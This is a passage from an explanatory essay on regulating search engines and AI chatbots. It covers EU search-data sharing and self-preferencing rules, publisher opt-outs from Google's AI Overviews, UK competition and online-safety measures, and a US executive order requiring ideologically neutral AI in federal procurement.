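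Google's first offer excluded chatbots and removed 90 to 100% of unique queries, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*. Unusual queries are especially valuable to our voter, because few people search for the candidates in one ward. These queries are also the most likely to identify someone, so the decision requires several layers of anonymisation. Google can base its price on what sharing the data costs it, but not on what it thinks the data is worth, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*.

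Resembling a search engine therefore benefits OpenAI under the DMA but brings it extra work under the DSA. Çetin and colleagues report that OpenAI has insisted ChatGPT is a "super assistant" rather than a search engine while lobbying for access to search indexes. The data-sharing duty doesn't depend on any of the three views and doesn't affect how answers are worded. Its main drawbacks are Google's lost advantage and any privacy risk that remains after the data is anonymised.

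A week later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranked Google's own services for flights, lodging, translation and sports results, among others, more favourably than similar services from other companies. The rule against this treats a search engine somewhat like a conduit, which should carry its owner's traffic and everyone else's on the same terms. That can conflict with the adviser view when users would rather see Google's own service first. The rule gives officials some control over how a results page looks but very little over the content of an answer about a candidate.

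Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ChatGPT could become subject to the DMA too. The law doesn't list generative AI as a covered service, but it does list search engines. OpenAI would first have to meet the DMA's tests, which are more demanding than the DSA's. If OpenAI met them, ChatGPT would have to rank other companies' services on the same terms as OpenAI's.

### Duties to publishers

In December 2025 the Commission also opened an inquiry under ordinary competition law into AI Overviews and AI Mode. It was concerned that Google used publishers' pages for these features without paying publishers or letting them opt out, according to Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025). SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025) adds that the Commission was also examining whether Google's privileged access to this content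 disadvantaged other AI developers. Google replied that the complaint "risks stifling innovation", DW reported.

Google announced an AI opt-out in June 2026. The European Commission then sent publishers a questionnaire about it, with answers due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publisher groups have since contributed evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. The inquiry could end in a fine of up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*).

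An opt-out may not help publishers much. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Suppose a local newspaper would get 100 visits from a set of searches without overviews. With overviews, it gets 62 visits from ordinary results and, say, 5 from links in the overviews. If it opts out alone, Google can still write the overviews from other pages, so the newspaper keeps the 62 visits and loses the 5. It gets back to 100 only if so many publishers opt out that Google stops showing overviews for those searches.

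An opt-out therefore lets publishers control how their work is used, but it probably won't bring back many readers. Payment would help the newspaper's finances more, and it would cost Google money on every answer that draws on a paid source. Both remedies treat the overview as a new product made from publishers' material, which is closer to the editor view than to the conduit view. Neither gives officials a say in the wording, though an opt-out can change the answer indirectly. If the newspaper opts out and the parties' websites don't, the voter's answer will rely more on what the parties say about themselves.

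### The United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, which lets it set rules for the company. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the separate Gemini assistant. In June 2026 UK regulators ordered Google to let publishers restrict the use of their content, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

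In January 2026 the authority had also proposed that Google should rank businesses fairly, including in its AI features, and give them a proper way to complain. The word "fairly" raises the same difficulty as "search neutrality". A duty to explain changes and investigate complaints is easier to enforce than a duty to rank results correctly, and it gives officials less influence over the results.

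The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a gap similar to the uncertainty in the EU. The Act covers services where users can encounter one another's content, and services that search more than one website or database. This includes ChatGPT when it searches the web, but mostly excludes chatbots that answer only from training and don't let users share content with each other. In February 2026, the government said it would close the gap by extending the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

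That change would treat a chatbot's developer as the source of illegal material, whereas the Act mostly treats companies as carriers of what other people post. Developers would need to test and filter more of their answers, and some would probably block lawful ones by mistake. But the change would not affect a lawful answer that gave two of the six candidates most of the space, because the duties concern illegal content. The Act therefore gives the British state less influence over political answers than the DSA gives the Commission, and it gives voters less protection against lopsided answers.

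### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires the language models US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. If a developer breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the developer for removing the model.

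Like the editor view, the order assumes that a developer's choices can give a model political leanings. It calls for the developer to make the model behave more like a conduit. But the order leans towards one side by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Another president could keep the rest of the wording and choose a different example.

The order doesn't apply to the version of an assistant our voter uses at home, but it could still affect that version, because a developer may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government. The First Amendment puts some limit on this kind of pressure. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government could not require organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution as a condition of funding for their work against AIDS, because the condition reached beyond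 the funded work. Agencies can probably insist on neutral answers in the product they buy, but they would have more trouble using a contract to control the answers in the company's other products.

The DSA and the American order carry different risks of political influence. The order names a disfavoured viewpoint, but its direct penalty is the loss of a government contract. The DSA doesn't name one, but it covers a product that many millions of Europeans use and comes with large fines.

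The order also lets developers comply by disclosing the instructions they give the model, the specifications for its behaviour or the results of their tests. Disclosure costs much less than retraining a model, and it lets buyers decide whether they object to the developer's choices. A similar rule for consumer assistants would fit the adviser view well. If a developer published an instruction to cover every candidate on the ballot, or to send all election questions to an official website, voters could consider it when choosing an assistant, and no official would have to decide what counts as a neutral answer.
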